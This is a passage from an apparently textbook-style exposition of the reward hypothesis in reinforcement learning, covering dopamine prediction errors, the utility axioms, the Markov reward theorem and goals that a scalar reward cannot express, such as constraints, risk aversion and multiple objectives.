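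Schultz and Ranulfo Romo recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that reached into a covered bin for a piece of apple, a piece of cookie or a raisin. Many of the neurons fired when the monkey's hand first touched the food, but not when it touched only the wire that held the food. In another task the monkeys could see and hear the bin open. After some training, the neurons fired when the bin opened and no longer responded to the touch of food.

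In later experiments, the neurons at first responded to apple juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a light meant they could press a lever for juice, the neurons responded to the light. When the researchers added a signal one second earlier that showed which of two levers would work, the response moved to that signal. When a monkey pressed the wrong lever and got nothing, many of the neurons fired below their normal rate at about the time the juice should have come.

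The temporal-difference error changes in the same way. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the juice produces an error of 1 before learning, because every prediction is 0. After learning, the signal raises the prediction from 0 to 1, which gives an error of 1 at that moment. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski described this correspondence in 1996, and by 2018 it was widely accepted among neuroscientists who study reward.

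Researchers added causal evidence by switching dopamine neurons on with light. Mice came to prefer the side of a chamber where they received bursts of dopamine activity. Rats kept responding for a reward that no longer came if researchers triggered a burst at the moment the rats would have expected it. These results show that dopamine drives learning, but not that it carries a temporal-difference error in particular. In fruit flies, activating certain dopamine neurons had the opposite effect and taught the flies to avoid something, much as an electric shock would.

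The anatomy of dopamine neurons also seemed to suit a single broadcast number, since one neuron can make about 500,000 contacts with other cells. If all dopamine neurons broadcast the same error, they should fire more or less together. But some neurons in Schultz's experiments did not fit this pattern, and by 2018 Sutton and Barto were reporting evidence that groups of dopamine neurons respond differently depending on which parts of the brain they supply. They also noted that dopamine does more than signal errors in predicted reward. In their view, sending different errors to different places could make sense when a decision has several parts, because each part could get its own share of credit or blame.

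Sutton and Barto think an animal's brain is unlikely to contain one master reward signal. They treat the reward in their equations as a summary of many signals from systems that evaluate how good or bad things are.

This weakens any argument that the reward hypothesis must be true because brains learn from one number. It does not refute the hypothesis, because a brain could use many different error signals and still behave as if it were maximising a single sum. If every dopamine neuron had fired in unison, that would have shown something about how animals learn, but it would not have settled whether one number can express everything they pursue.

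### Choosing and learning

An agent that chooses by maximising must compare its options on one scale, but it can learn from much richer signals. Sutton and Barto extend the value function to predict the future sum of any signal, such as a sound, a colour or another prediction. Each of these predictions can have its own temporal-difference error.

Learning to make extra predictions can help an agent earn reward even when the reward does not depend on them. If a network shares its early layers among several tasks, features it learns while predicting changes in an image can also be used to predict reward. Sutton and Barto report that this has greatly sped up learning in many cases. Language models can also learn from written feedback. Murphy describes judges that explain their scores, for instance by pointing out a factual error, and a method called GEPA that uses such comments to rewrite a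 model's prompt without changing its parameters.

A prediction can trigger an action directly. Sutton and Barto describe a vacuum-cleaning robot that learns to predict whether its battery will run out before it gets back to the charger, and turns back as soon as the prediction rises above zero. The robot needs no common scale for dirt and battery charge, because its designer has decided that keeping the battery charged takes priority over cleaning. If it had to decide whether cleaning one more room was worth a small risk of running out of charge, it would need a way to weigh the cleaning against that risk.

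## When a goal can be written as a reward

A designer who wants the vacuum-cleaning robot to weigh cleaning against risk needs to know how much risk a given amount of cleaning is worth, and some goals may not specify this. To identify which goals a reward can express, Bowling and colleagues started from preferences instead of numbers and proved what conditions the preferences must meet for some reward to reproduce them.

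A history is the sequence of everything the agent observes and does, and it can have any finite length, including zero. Chance affects which history occurs, so each policy produces a probability distribution over histories, which decision theorists call a lottery. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between these lotteries. The environment limits which lotteries an agent can bring about, but it is not part of the goal.

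### Four axioms

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what follows if preferences between lotteries obey a few axioms, now usually stated as four. Suppose the can-collecting robot has three kinds of day. On a busy day it collects 20 cans and needs one rescue, on a quiet day it collects 16 and needs none, and on a poor day it collects 10 and needs one. Its designer prefers a busy day to a quiet one and a quiet day to a poor one.

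Completeness means that the designer can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or finding them equally good.

Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This designer must therefore prefer a busy day to a poor one.

Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes the preference between them. In symbols, A ≿ B ("A is at least as good as B") exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for every lottery C and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1. For example, suppose two coins have the same chance of landing heads. Both bring a poor day on tails, but on heads the first brings a busy day and the second a quiet day. A designer who prefers busy days to quiet ones must prefer the first coin, however small the chance of heads.

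Continuity means that if A ≿ B ≿ C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The designer must therefore be indifferent between a quiet day for certain and some gamble that yields either a busy day or a poor day. Suppose this gamble gives a 90% chance of a busy day and a 10% chance of a poor one.

### From gambles to utilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if a utility function can assign each outcome a number so that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote the theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

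*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) describes how to build the utility function. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. Every other outcome gets its break-even chance, which is the probability of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent between a quiet day and a gamble with a 90% chance of the best outcome, a quiet day has a utility of 0.9.

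This answer also settles how many cans a rescue is worth. If each can counts as 1 and a rescue costs *w*, a busy day is worth 20 − *w*, a quiet day 16 and a poor day 10 − *w*. The designer's indifference then gives

0.9 × (20 − *w*) + 0.1 × (10 − *w*) = 19 − *w* = 16,

so *w* is 3. If the break-even chance had been 95%, a rescue would have cost 3.5 cans.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves all comparisons unchanged, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which of two days is warmer.

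### A reward that depends on the whole past

The four axioms are already enough for one kind of reward. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step *t* that follows a history *h* as the utility it adds:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history *h* with *t* appended. The rewards over a whole history add up to its utility minus the constant utility of the empty history, because the intermediate utilities cancel. So if a reward may depend on the entire past, the reward hypothesis is true of every goal that satisfies the four axioms.

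In general, calculating the reward this way requires remembering everything that has happened. Suppose a delivery robot has two possible steps, delivering today's newspaper to a flat and delivering a parcel there. Its designer assigns a utility of 0 to the empty history, 1 to the newspaper alone, 2 to the parcel alone, and 2 to the newspaper followed by the parcel, because delivering the newspaper first delays the parcel. Under the formula, the parcel earns a reward of 2 if it comes first but only 2 − 1 = 1 if it comes after the newspaper. The parcel's reward therefore depends on what happened earlier, but the methods of the previous section need a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

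### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. It relies on choices between lotteries, which can show how strong a preference is. If someone prefers A to B exactly as strongly as they prefer C to D, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so they will be indifferent between a fair coin flip that gives A or D and one that gives B or C.

The new axiom concerns what happens to a preference when the same first step *t* comes before both options. It requires the gap between them to shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on the step but not on the options. Stated as an indifference (~) between two lotteries, for all A and B, this becomes

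1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

where t·A means that *t* comes first and A follows. If γ(t) is 1, both lotteries are fair coins. On the first coin the extra step delays A, and on the second it delays B. The designer must not care which of them it delays, even if A is far better than B.

The familiar form of the return now follows in a few lines. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, take A to be a history *h*, and take B to be the empty history. The two lotteries must have equal expected utilities:

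1/(1 + γ(t)) u(t·h) + 0 = 1/(1 + γ(t)) u(t) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) u(h)

Multiplying by 1 + γ(t), and writing r(t) for the utility of the single step *t*, gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. A history of three steps therefore has the utility r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

The proof also works in reverse. If the equation holds, u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) for every A, and rearranging this gives the axiom. The Markov reward theorem therefore states that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if a Markov reward and a discount for each step reproduce them. Bowling and colleagues have since formalised the theorem in Lean 4, so any remaining dispute is about the axioms and definitions, not the proof.

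The preferences determine the discount γ(t). If γ(t) is the same number below 1 at every step, the result is the usual discounted return. If it is always 1, the result is a plain sum. A step with γ(t) = 0 ends an episode because nothing after it counts. Engineers often tune the discount factor, but economists derive it from preferences, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived a single discount factor between 0 and 1 from the assumptions that preferences depend on relative delays rather than calendar dates and that people would rather have a given reward sooner.

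The theorem applies to rankings of lotteries over finite histories, but policies can run forever. Bowling and colleagues therefore assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, it always leads to a lottery at least as good. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural choice but only one of several. This criterion can leave policies unranked even when all five axioms hold. Without discounting, a policy that earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on has a running total that alternates between 1 and 0. A policy that earns 0.5 once and then nothing stays at 0.5, so neither policy stays ahead of the other.

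### Newspapers and parcels

For the delivery robot, the reward for the newspaper must be r(a) = u(a) = 1, and the reward for the parcel must be r(b) = 2. The newspaper followed by the parcel has a utility of 2, so

2 = 1 + γ(a) × 2

and γ(a) must be 0.5. The designer then has no further say over a second copy of the same newspaper. Its utility follows from the numbers already fixed: u(a then a) = 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

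Many designers would call the second copy worthless and set u(a then a) to 1. The table compares the two.

| History | Utility from r and γ | Utility if a second copy is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 1 | 1 |
| Parcel | 2 | 2 |
| Newspaper, then parcel | 2 | 2 |
| Newspaper, then newspaper | 1.5 | 1 |

No Markov reward fits the last column. The third row requires γ(a) = 0.5, but the fourth requires 1 = 1 + γ(a) × 1, so γ(a) would have to be 0.

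The remedy is for the observation to record whether the flat already has its newspaper. The first copy and a repeat are then different steps and can have different rewards. If the first copy earns 1 with a discount of 0.5, a repeat earns 0 with a discount of 1, and the parcel earns 2, then two copies have a utility of 1 and the newspaper followed by the parcel still has a utility of 2.

Such records can become large. A robot that must deliver one newspaper to each of 30 flats has to record which flats it has served, and there are more than a billion possible combinations (2³⁰).

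Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that builds a reward from a designer's preferences. It finds the utility of each single step and of each step done twice in a row, then calculates the discount as

γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1

With u(a then a) = 1.5, this gives 0.5, the correct value. For the designer who wants only one copy, it gives 0, and the resulting reward would value the newspaper followed by the parcel at 1 instead of 2. The algorithm would not detect the error because it never queries that combination. It is intended only for preferences already known to satisfy the axioms.

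### What the numbers mean

The theorem fixes the reward up to a positive scale factor. Doubling both of the delivery robot's rewards doubles the utility of every history and leaves all comparisons unchanged. Adding a constant can change the comparisons. If both rewards rise by 1, to 2 and 3, the newspaper followed by the parcel is worth 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 and the parcel alone is worth 3. The designer was indifferent between these histories, but the longer one now has higher utility.

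Adding a constant is harmless in an endless discounted task, but the theorem also compares histories of different lengths, including the empty one.

A reward of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself. Abel and Ho compare rewards to words and preferences to what the words refer to, so two rewards have the same meaning if they produce the same ranking. Because the scale is arbitrary, we also can't tell from two agents' rewards alone which agent cares more about an outcome, which matters when adding the rewards together.

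### The agent's goal and the designer's

The theorem can apply to two kinds of goal. Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective if it is the agent's own. The preferences then concern histories of what the agent itself observes and does, and the agent can compute the reward from those observations.

An objective goal belongs to a designer, who may see things the agent cannot. The delivery robot might be unable to tell whether it left the parcel at the right door, while its designer hears about it from the tenants. The five axioms then apply to the designer's preferences over their own observations, and the designer sends the agent a number at each step.

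In this version the designer applies the discounts before sending the rewards, so the agent only has to add them up. For a newspaper followed by a parcel, the robot receives 1 and then 0.5 × 2 = 1. The agent still receives a single number from outside, as in the standard picture, but the number for a parcel now depends on earlier steps. Bowling and colleagues mention an alternative in which the designer sends the reward and the discount separately.

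The theorem gives a reward that ranks outcomes as the designer does, but an agent may do better with a different reward, as in Sorg's example of the worm-seeking bird.

### Earlier results and later corrections

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) was the first paper to derive this kind of equation for reinforcement learning from axioms of rationality. It uses seven axioms about preferences between pairs, each consisting of a starting state and a policy. Four are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the other three concern planning. The most important of those three is dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to have the same preference between two plans just before and just after it takes the action that precedes them. The resulting reward and discount both depend on the state and action.

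In Pitis's result, the discount can exceed 1 for some steps, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering. Economists had ruled out discounts above 1 because repeating such a step forever would make utilities grow without limit. Pitis replied that such sequences may be impossible, and that a chess program's preferences need not cover playing the same opening move forever.

Pitis also showed that a constant discount can be too restrictive. In one example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, and it can climb down but not up. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. Pitis also assigned utilities to four routes that switch paths. A three-state MDP with a constant discount of 0.9 that matches the utilities of the high path and the switching routes gives the low path −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses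 their order. No other constant discount below 1 works either, yet the utilities satisfy all seven axioms.

For any constant discount below 1, however, some reward reproduces the best policy and its value correctly, though it may rank the other policies incorrectly. That error matters for an agent that never finds the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar equation in 2022 by adding a single axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. Their axiom, memorylessness, requires that past events never change the agent's preferences between possible futures. Under this axiom, each step has a reward and a positive multiplier, which may exceed 1, that scales the value of everything that comes later. A stronger axiom, additivity, sets every multiplier to 1, which gives the plain sum of rewards in Sutton and Barto's wording. A still stronger one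 makes the utility of a history depend only on where it starts and ends. That suits freestyle swimming, where only reaching the finish first counts, but not gymnastics, where the judges score the whole routine.

Bowling and colleagues showed that temporal γ-indifference covers the first two axioms. They also state that it is equivalent to memorylessness if the discount can be any non-negative number, but this fails when the discount is 0, because after a step that ends the game, all futures are equally good, even those the agent ranked differently before. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) fixes this by adding an exception for such steps to the definition of memorylessness.

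### Are the axioms reasonable?

Completeness is the easiest of the four older axioms to doubt. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether anyone can rank virtues such as justice and mercy. Being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a small pay rise, while someone who cannot compare them may still be just as torn. Abel and colleagues warn that anyone who writes down a Markov reward has ruled out such cases, perhaps without noticing. An agent still has to act, so its designer may need to settle the comparison anyway, but the resulting reward contains a decision that was not part of the original goal.

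Transitivity has a strong defence. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original option and less money.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue for independence as follows. Suppose somebody has tossed the coin but not yet revealed the result. If it landed on the side that brings C either way, the choice makes no difference. If it landed on the other side, the choice determines the outcome, so the better option is preferable. The better option is therefore the right choice in both cases.

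One objection to independence is that people sometimes care whether a choice is made by chance. A parent with one concert ticket and two children may think it equally good for either child to go, and still prefer to toss a coin because that is fair. Under independence, the toss can't be better than choosing a child. A defender can reply that "went after a fair toss" and "went because a parent chose" are different histories, and that a preference between different histories doesn't violate any axiom. The reply works, but if a defender may always add detail to the histories, hardly any behaviour could count against independence.

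Some popular learning methods also conflict with independence because they add a bonus for varied behaviour. An agent that tosses a fair coin between two actions worth 1 each may then value its position at 1.69 instead of 1. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) proposes applying independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. The bonus then represents the value of being able to choose.

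Continuity fails for anyone who gives one aim absolute priority, such as a designer who would reject any risk of injury for any number of cans. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that without continuity, the reward may have to be a list of numbers, with later entries used only to break ties. But people ordinarily accept small risks for modest gains, as when they drive to a shop instead of walking.

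The fifth axiom is not a requirement of rationality in the same way, since wanting one newspaper and no more is not irrational. The designer's preferences violate the axiom only because the observation leaves out a relevant fact, and adding it removes the violation. Pitis describes a general way to do this for preferences that depend on the past, which is to treat two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about what to do next. But even a small environment can then have infinitely many states.

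The axiom also rules out some forms of impatience, such as hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a designer divides each reward by 1 plus the number of steps of delay, so that successive rewards have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. With a constant discount of 1/2 per step, the third weight would be 1/4. Psychologists use hyperbolic discounting to explain why people change their minds as time passes. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a person prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but after 100 days would rather have the $100 at once than wait another day for the $110. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that discounting by a constant factor per step is the only form that never produces such reversals.

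Psychologists, including Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have documented many other ways in which people depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that this evidence concerns behaviour, whereas the axioms concern goals, and that someone can pursue a consistent goal badly, as a chess player does when he wants to win but blunders.

That reply protects the theorem, but it makes it harder to find out whether people's goals satisfy the axioms, because their choices are no longer decisive evidence. It also depends on whether people see their own inconsistent choices as mistakes. Someone who takes the $100 and later calls it a moment of weakness may well have a goal that fits the axioms. But if someone stands by both choices after careful thought, no single ranking of histories describes what that person wants, and calling the behaviour a mistake would just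 assume that the person's goal fits the axioms.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem given its definition of a goal, but questions whether that definition covers all goal-directed behaviour. A bacterium regulates its temperature and acidity and moves towards food, all of which helps it live long enough to reproduce. The paper treats the resulting open-ended evolution as a different kind of goal-directed behaviour from the pursuit of a fixed objective. Whether that counts against the reward hypothesis depends on how broadly Sutton and Barto meant "goals and purposes".

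## Goals that a scalar reward cannot express

Critics of the reward hypothesis have proposed many goals as counterexamples. The five axioms help identify the problem with each one and show whether a designer can fix it by recording more in the state or must change the goal or the method.

### Light in exactly one room

Suppose a robot walks back and forth between two rooms, and on each visit it switches the lamp there on or off. Its designer wants exactly one room lit and does not care which. The state records only which room the robot is in. Of the four deterministic policies, the designer would accept the one that lights only the first room and the one that lights only the second.

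Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward fits a task such as lighting exactly one of two rooms. In their main definition, a reward fits if every acceptable policy earns the same highest expected return and every other policy earns less. For a policy that turns the light on in the first room and off in the second to be optimal, "on" must be a best action in the first room and "off" a best action in the second. The reverse policy is also acceptable, so the opposite actions must be best too. Both actions are then optimal in each room, so leaving both rooms lit or both dark is also optimal.

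A scalar reward still cannot express the goal under a looser definition, which lets the two acceptable policies earn different returns as long as both earn more than the other two. Changing the robot's action in one room turns an acceptable policy into an unacceptable one, which earns less. A policy that no such change can improve is optimal, so both acceptable policies are optimal and the first argument applies again.

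Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom, which lets an earlier step weaken or eliminate a preference between two continuations but not reverse it. Here the preference reverses, because the designer prefers "off" in the second room if the robot has lit the first, and "on" if it has left the first dark.

The goal can be expressed if the state also records whether the other room is lit. The robot then has four states instead of two, and a reward of 1 for leaving exactly one lamp on is enough. Similarly, if a robot should cross a grid in a straight line, in any direction, the state must record its direction of travel, because its position alone doesn't show which way it has been going.

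Abel and colleagues give another counterexample that is easier to dismiss. A designer wants an agent to stay in its starting state, but also to take a particular action in a second state that it will never reach. Two policies that differ only in the second state produce identical histories, so no reward can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues reply that a preference between policies should depend on what the policies bring about, so this preference conflicts with their definition of a goal rather than with any axiom. If the designer worries that someone might move the agent into the second state, then that state is reachable, and a reward for the action taken there can distinguish the policies.

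### How often a reward exists

Abel and colleagues test whether a reward exists for a given task by setting up a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the average discounted number of times the policy collects that reward. Requiring one policy to have a higher expected return than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the rewards. The solver either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

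They ran this procedure in small environments on 200 random tasks per setting, each task being a set of acceptable policies. By default, an environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and a set had two policies. The share of tasks that a reward could express was below 100% in nearly all settings, and it fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies, which form 3,240 pairs. If every policy visits every state, a reward can single out a pair only when its two policies differ in exactly one state, because otherwise mixtures of the two are just as good. Only 324 pairs, or 10%, meet that condition. In the two-room example, the four policies form 15 possible sets of acceptable policies. A reward can express nine of them under the strict definition and 13 under the looser one. It cannot express "exactly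 one room lit" or "both rooms lit or both dark" under either definition.

Designers do not choose policies at random, so these shares are poor evidence of how often a scalar reward cannot express a real task. But the experiment does show that such failures are not limited to a few contrived cases.

When a scalar reward can express a goal, an agent can also learn well from it. Abel and colleagues tested this in a grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. They counted two policies as acceptable, both extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, an agent with the reward from the linear programme quickly learned an acceptable policy. An agent with the usual reward, 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, settled on slightly different behaviour because that reward made other policies optimal.

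### Reward machines

A reward machine is a general tool for specifying tasks that depend on the past. It is a small diagram of stages, with rules for moving from one stage to the next and a reward for each move. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a simulated office that must complete sub-tasks in a fixed order and earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 as it reaches them. The reward due depends on the current stage as well as the agent's position.

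*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines the stage with the environment's state, so the agent can learn one value function over both. Earlier methods usually learned a separate value function for each stage. A four-stage task in an office with 100 positions has 400 combined states, and the agent has to learn what to do in each.

An ordinary reward machine has a fixed number of stages, so it cannot count without limit. For example, it cannot check that a robot has delivered exactly as many parcels as it collected if there is no cap on the number. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) removes this restriction with a richer kind of machine that can count. Both kinds of machine extend what the reward can depend on, but they still give the agent a scalar reward at each step.

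### Constraints

Many designers want to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Bowling and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of expressing such a goal with a scalar reward, using an agent that acts twice and chooses L or R each time. Its goal is to maximise the expected total of a base reward while keeping the expected total of a second reward at zero or above.

| Actions | Base reward | Second reward |
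|---|---|---|
| L, L | 1 | −1 |
| L, R | 0 | −1 |
| R, L | 1 | −1 |
| R, R | 0 | 1 |

A fair coin toss between RL and RR has an expected base reward of 0.5 and an expected second reward of 0, so it meets the constraint. Choosing LL for certain does not meet it, so the designer prefers the coin toss. Mixing each option half and half with RR reverses this preference, which violates independence. The mixture with the coin toss has an expected base reward of 0.25 and an expected second reward of 0.5, while the mixture with LL has 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so the designer prefers the one with LL for its higher base reward.

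Continuity fails as well. A coin toss between LR and RR also meets the constraint but earns no base reward on average, so it ranks below the coin toss between RL and RR. Both are better than LL. Continuity requires some mixture of the RL and RR coin toss with LL to be exactly as good as the LR and RR coin toss, but a mixture with any chance of LL breaks the constraint and so is worse.

If the designer adds λ times the second reward to the base reward as a penalty, no value of λ singles out the policy the designer wants, which is to toss a fair coin. RR then scores λ, while LL and RL score 1 − λ. If λ is below 0.5, the agent always breaks the constraint. If λ is above 0.5, it always chooses RR and earns no base reward. At exactly 0.5, every policy that avoids LR is equally good, including always choosing LL.

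Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that if a goal combines several rewards and some Markov reward ranks all policies as the goal does, then a fixed weighted sum of the original rewards does so too. A constrained goal has no such sum unless the constraint makes no difference or both rewards rank policies identically. Specialised algorithms can pursue constrained goals directly, but using them means giving up the standard methods.

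Whether this counts against the reward hypothesis depends on why the designer set the limit. A limit on average spending may reflect a budget that really is fixed. Often, though, a limit replaces a trade-off that nobody wanted to work out, and a designer who would accept a tiny breach for an enormous gain would do better with a penalty. If the designer never wants the agent to take a certain action, removing it from the agent's options is simpler than using a limit or a penalty, as İpek's team did with the memory controller.

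### Risk

Bowling and colleagues consider a designer who dislikes variable returns and so uses the mean return minus λ times the variance, a measure of spread. The agent first receives 0 or 1 from a fair coin toss, then chooses to receive 0 or 1. The last column of the table uses λ = 4.

| Policy | Total if coin gives 0 | Total if coin gives 1 | Mean | Variance | Mean − 4 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
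| Always choose 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always choose 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Copy the coin | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Choose the opposite | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25λ and always choosing the opposite of the coin scores 1, so the second policy scores higher when λ exceeds 2. A memoryless policy cannot choose the opposite if the state does not include the coin's result, and choosing at random only adds variance. But every Markov reward in an MDP has an optimal policy that is memoryless, so no Markov reward can make the policy this designer wants the only optimal one.

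Bowling and colleagues again attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the coin's result to the state. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues instead argue that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals, and they cite a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in each option. Under independence, anyone who prefers the certain $1 million should therefore also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million.

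Both diagnoses are correct for the variance penalty. If the state includes the coin, a reward for choosing the opposite produces the right behaviour. But no reward, even one that depends on the whole history, can rank every lottery by its mean minus four times its variance. A designer who ranks lotteries this way prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1. If each amount is instead received with probability one half, and 0 otherwise, the scores become −3 and −0.5, so the preference reverses, which cannot happen when lotteries are ranked by expected reward.

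The variance penalty is also a strange goal. Choosing the opposite always brings a reward of 1, whereas always choosing 1 brings at least that and brings 2 half the time. A designer who prefers the first policy gives up the chance of a higher reward without avoiding a lower one.

A more sensible way to be cautious is to value each extra unit of return less than the one before. Suppose the designer's utility is the square root of the total return, and the agent must choose between a certain 1 and an even chance of 3 or nothing. If the agent has earned nothing so far, the certain 1 is better, with a utility of 1 against an expected utility of 0.87 for the gamble. If it has already earned 6, the gamble is better, with an expected utility of 2.72 against 2.65 for the certain 1. The right choice depends on past earnings, so the fifth axiom fails, although the other four hold.

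Skalse and Abate proved that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice, no Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root of another reward's return. If two rewards rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions identically, their returns can differ only by a scale factor and a constant. Taking the square root keeps the ranking but changes the returns in a different way. The theorem covers all conceivable sequences, including those that a particular environment may make impossible, so the limit need not hold in every environment. For example, it does not hold where each state can be reached by only one path, because the state then already contains the past.

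In other cases, the designer can add the running total to the state and, at each step, reward the agent with the increase in the total's square root. Abel and Ho point to 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that uses this kind of record, called a stock, for goals such as keeping a total within a given range. The agent then has to learn how to act at every level of the stock, which takes more experience than learning a single rule for all levels.

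### Several objectives

Bowling and colleagues describe a self-driving taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. The simplest way to combine such aims is to give each a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores, but some compromises cannot be reached with any weights. Suppose a designer scores three outcomes on two aims, with weight *w* on the first aim and 1 − *w* on the second.

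| Outcome | First score | Second score | Weighted sum | Worse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2*w* | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 − 2*w* | 1 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The weighted sums for A and B add up to 4, so one of them is always at least 2, and C never has the highest sum. But a rule that maximises the lower of the two scores picks C.

However, an agent that tosses a fair coin between A and B gets an expected score of 2 on each aim, which beats C on both. A designer who cares about the worse of the two *expected* scores should therefore prefer the coin toss. No weights make the coin toss the single best option either, since even at *w* = 0.5 it only ties with A and B. This designer's rule breaks independence, which requires that if A and B are equally good, mixing B with A is no better than A alone.

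C is the right choice for a designer who cares about the worse of the two scores in every run. That preference satisfies the four older axioms because it ranks options by the average utility of their complete histories. It violates only the fifth, because which aim the agent should work on next depends on how much of each it already has. Recording the running totals for both aims fixes this violation.

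Strict priority between goals is harder to express with a scalar reward. If the can-collecting robot must minimise expected rescues and count cans only to break ties, a large enough penalty for each rescue will reproduce that order among a finite number of policies. If the robot may also act at random, two policies can differ in expected rescues by an arbitrarily small amount, so no finite penalty is large enough for every pair. Strict priority therefore violates the continuity axiom.

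In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) used such cases to dispute the claim by Silver and colleagues that maximising reward is enough for intelligence. Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" and that solving the general problem would also solve special cases such as multi-objective learning. Vamplew and colleagues answered that fixed weights exclude some good compromises. They also argued that scalar reward is the special case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry and methods for vectors therefore cover scalars as well.

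They also argued that separate rewards make an agent more adaptable. If a rescue becomes worth five cans instead of three, a robot that has learned to predict cans and rescues separately can recalculate its preferences at once, while one that has only received the combined reward has to learn again.

Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is less convincing. Animals have separate drives for food, water, warmth and company, and they argue that pain and hunger could not share one signal because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But a single reward can depend on how hungry the animal is and can penalize pain heavily and immediately, so different time scales don't prevent the two from sharing a scale of value.

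Defenders of scalar reward can also point out that an agent with ten separate rewards must still choose one action, so something has to rank the options. Skalse and Abate define a multi-objective goal as taking several rewards and returning a complete ranking of policies. The need for a ranking does not establish the reward hypothesis, because a ranking of whole policies need not come from numbers that the agent can collect step by step and add up. For example, the ranking given by the rule that maximises the worse expected score does not come from such numbers.

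Skalse and Abate suggest that a policy-gradient method can directly increase the value of such a rule if it is a smooth function of the expected returns. Suppose the value is the product of two expected returns. When the returns are 3 and 1, a small gain in the second raises the product three times as much as an equal gain in the first, so the update gives the second three times the weight. These weights depend on the current returns, so they change as the agent learns. If the returns become 1 and 3, the first gets three times the weight of the second.

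### Incomparable values

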